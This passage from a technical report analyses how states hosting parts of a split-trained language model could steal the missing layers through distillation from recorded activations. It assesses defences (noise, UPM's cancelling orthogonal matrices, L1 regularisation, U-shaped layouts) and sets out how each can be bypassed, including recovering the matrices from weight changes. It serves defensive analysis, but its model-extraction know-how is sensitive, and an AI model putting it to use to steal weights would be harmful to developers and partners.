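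Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a result that has a 10% chance without a particular document can have at most a 27% chance with it. With ε = 5, the chance can be up to 148 times as high, so the guarantee allows almost any difference.

Differential privacy guarantees protection for individual records. That guarantee offers little protection for the behaviour of the missing layers, which doesn't depend much on any one document. Shabbir and colleagues also cite seven studies in which differential privacy alone failed to protect even private data from advanced attacks on split learning.

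Noise is a particularly poor defence against layer-wise distillation because it averages out. If the true value of a number in a₂ is 1.0, the noisy recordings for similar inputs might be 1.3, 0.9 and 0.8. The substitute learns their average, which is 1.0. The host state needs more examples to get an accurate average, but a traffic log contains billions. The next stage in the real pipeline can't average out the noise in this way because it receives only one noisy activation for each token.

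Noise may work better against attacks that try to recover the text, because these often depend on matching a single token exactly. It stopped Qiu and colleagues' attack on activation gradients, but it stopped Dong and colleagues' attacks on activations only when there was enough noise to badly damage the model's output.

### Random matrices that cancel out

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (UPM) scrambles the activations with random matrices, which, unlike noise, don't make them less accurate. Long and colleagues designed the system for public networks where anyone can contribute computing power and a dishonest participant could copy every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

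At regular intervals, each stage generates a random invertible matrix T and shares T and its inverse T⁻¹ with the next stage. The sending stage multiplies its output weights by T, and the receiving stage multiplies its input weights by T⁻¹, so the two changes cancel. Both stages are then supposed to delete the matrices.

For example, suppose site A's last calculation multiplies the vector (1, 1) by a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Site B's first calculation multiplies the result by a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). Let T be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which turns any vector (p, q) into (−q, p).

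| Versions joined | Rows of A's matrix | A sends | Rows of B's matrix | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old A, old B | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) and (1, 1) | (4, 2) |
| New A, new B | (−1, 1) and (−1, 0) | (−2, 1) | (−1, −1) and (2, 0) | (4, 2) |
| Old A, new B | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (−1, −1) and (2, 0) | (3, −1) |
| New A, old B | (−1, 1) and (−1, 0) | (−2, 1) | (2, 0) and (1, 1) | (−3, 1) |

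In a transformer, the changes at a stage's two boundaries become linked because each layer adds its input to its output. An attacker therefore needs copies of every stage from within three consecutive changes. If an attacker controls 0.1% of the machines in a network with ten stages and ten copies of each, it would almost certainly hold every stage at some point over 10,000 changes. But by Long and colleagues' formula, its chance of getting them all within three consecutive changes is about 6 in a trillion.

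The method has little effect on final loss, training time or memory use. Long and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.9 billion tokens, and the final loss was within 0.01 of that in ordinary training. Changing the matrices every 100 steps added 1.6% to the training time and less than 1% to memory use. In the Llama 3 405B example, 100 steps would take about ten minutes.

To keep training stable, T should be *orthogonal*, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The method also needs an optimizer such as Muon. It doesn't work with AdamW, a common choice for large models, because AdamW stores squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs the method needs to convert the stored values. The team ran all its tests on single machines, so the overhead across a real network is unknown.

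### What the 60% figure measures

Long and colleagues needed at least 60% as much computation as training from scratch to bring their mismatched Llama 3.2 1B model to a perplexity of 20, and about 80% to reach 17.

A model split between a few countries would probably be easier to repair. In the test, no layer fit the next one. A three-site pipeline would have only two mismatched boundaries, because the layers within each stage still fit together. Long and colleagues mention that when only a few boundaries didn't match, the best learning rate was close to the one for ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that less retraining was needed, but they don't report how much.

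The test also doesn't cover distillation from recorded traffic, in which a host state trains a substitute to produce the vectors that the next stage expects. An orthogonal matrix doesn't make this harder, because it leaves the distance between vectors unchanged:

‖v′T − vT‖² = ‖v′ − v‖².

If the substitute's output v′ is close to the original output v, it stays just as close after both are multiplied by T. Between two changes of matrix, the state at site C could therefore train on its recordings of a₂ exactly as before. The changes would matter only when it combined recordings from different intervals, which it would need to do because ten minutes of the Llama run covers just 1.7 billion tokens.

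### A neighbour that takes part in every change

UPM's guarantee assumes that the attacker misses some of the changes. To join stages copied in March and June, the attacker would need the product of all the matrices used in between. A participant that was absent for part of that time wouldn't have it.

The state hosting site B is always present. Its site generates or receives every matrix at both of its boundaries, and the other sites can't check that it deletes them. The state doesn't have to store them all, because it can multiply each new matrix into a running product and use that product to convert the whole log to a single format, as if the matrices had never changed. Long and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that anyone who stored the product could exactly undo the changes, so their guarantee doesn't cover a permanent neighbour.

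The state could work out the matrix even if it were kept secret, because site B has to apply T⁻¹ to its own weights and the state can compare them before and after the change. In the example above, the inverse of B's old matrix has rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1). Multiplying B's new matrix by this inverse gives T⁻¹, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Only hardware that hid B's weights from the state could prevent this, and such hardware would also hide the traffic.

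A state that missed some changes might still be able to work out the combined matrix by comparing activations of the same text from before and after them. Training batches rarely repeat, but developers often run the same test texts through a model at intervals to measure its progress, which would give the state the repeated inputs it needs. Its estimate would be imperfect because the weights also change during training.

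The method could still help at boundaries between sites that the state doesn't control. Site C never handles the matrices used between A and B, so if its government's spies stole A's stage in March and B's in June, the two stages wouldn't work together. The method adds so little overhead that this protection may be worth having. However, sites normally save checkpoints at the same training step, so a thief with access to both sets of files could choose a matching pair.

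### Weakening the layers the attacker holds

Li and colleagues, who attacked split image classifiers from a position like site A's, also tested *L1 regularisation* as a defence. It adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the absolute size of the weights. They applied it only to the first layers, which the attacker holds, to make those layers less useful for training a replacement for the rest.

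The table shows the results for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with five layers missing. The attacker trained its replacement layers on 1,000 real images.

| Strength of penalty | Original model's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.71% | 90.23% | 1.5 points |
| 0.00005 | 90.43% | 87.45% | 3.0 points |
| 0.0001 | 88.37% | 82.18% | 6.2 points |
| 0.0002 | 85.00% | 76.45% | 8.6 points |

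The strongest penalty lowered the attacker's accuracy by about 14 points, but it also lowered the original model's accuracy by nearly 7. With four layers missing, the same penalty reduced the original's accuracy by 8.5 points, and the attacker's was still only 2.4 points below it. Partners who have paid for a frontier model are unlikely to accept accuracy losses this large.

The defence also doesn't hide anything in the traffic. The test used the Train attack, which uses no gradients. With all of the training text, a state hosting site A could probably make up for weaker first layers by training for longer.

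### Giving one trusted site both ends of the model

Changing the layout does not reduce accuracy, but it mostly changes which state can learn the most. Like the V-shaped placement, a *U-shaped* layout gives both ends of the model to one participant, so only that participant needs the text and the predictions. Each other site holds a single block of layers.

In a 12-layer model, for example, the most trusted country could host site A with layers 1–2 and 11–12, while site B has layers 3–6 and site C has layers 7–10. Neither B nor C would have complete input-output pairs for any layers they lack, even if they pooled their logs. This U-shaped layout requires three boundary crossings instead of two, so it adds 50% more traffic. Site A, which computes the loss, would still have complete pairs for all eight layers it lacks.

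Shabbir and colleagues warn that changing the layout is not enough to protect private data, because every form of split learning still sends activations or gradients to someone else. The U shape could even make the text easier to recover. In the 12-layer example, activations reach site B after two layers instead of four, so the state there would have fewer layers to copy before it could decode them.

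Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off with images. When they moved one layer from the client to the server, the client found it harder to copy the server's part of the model. But the server could reconstruct the client's images more accurately, with the average squared error falling from 0.0217 to 0.0114. Partners who care more about protecting the text than the weights could therefore put most of site A's layers at the start of the model and only a few at the end.
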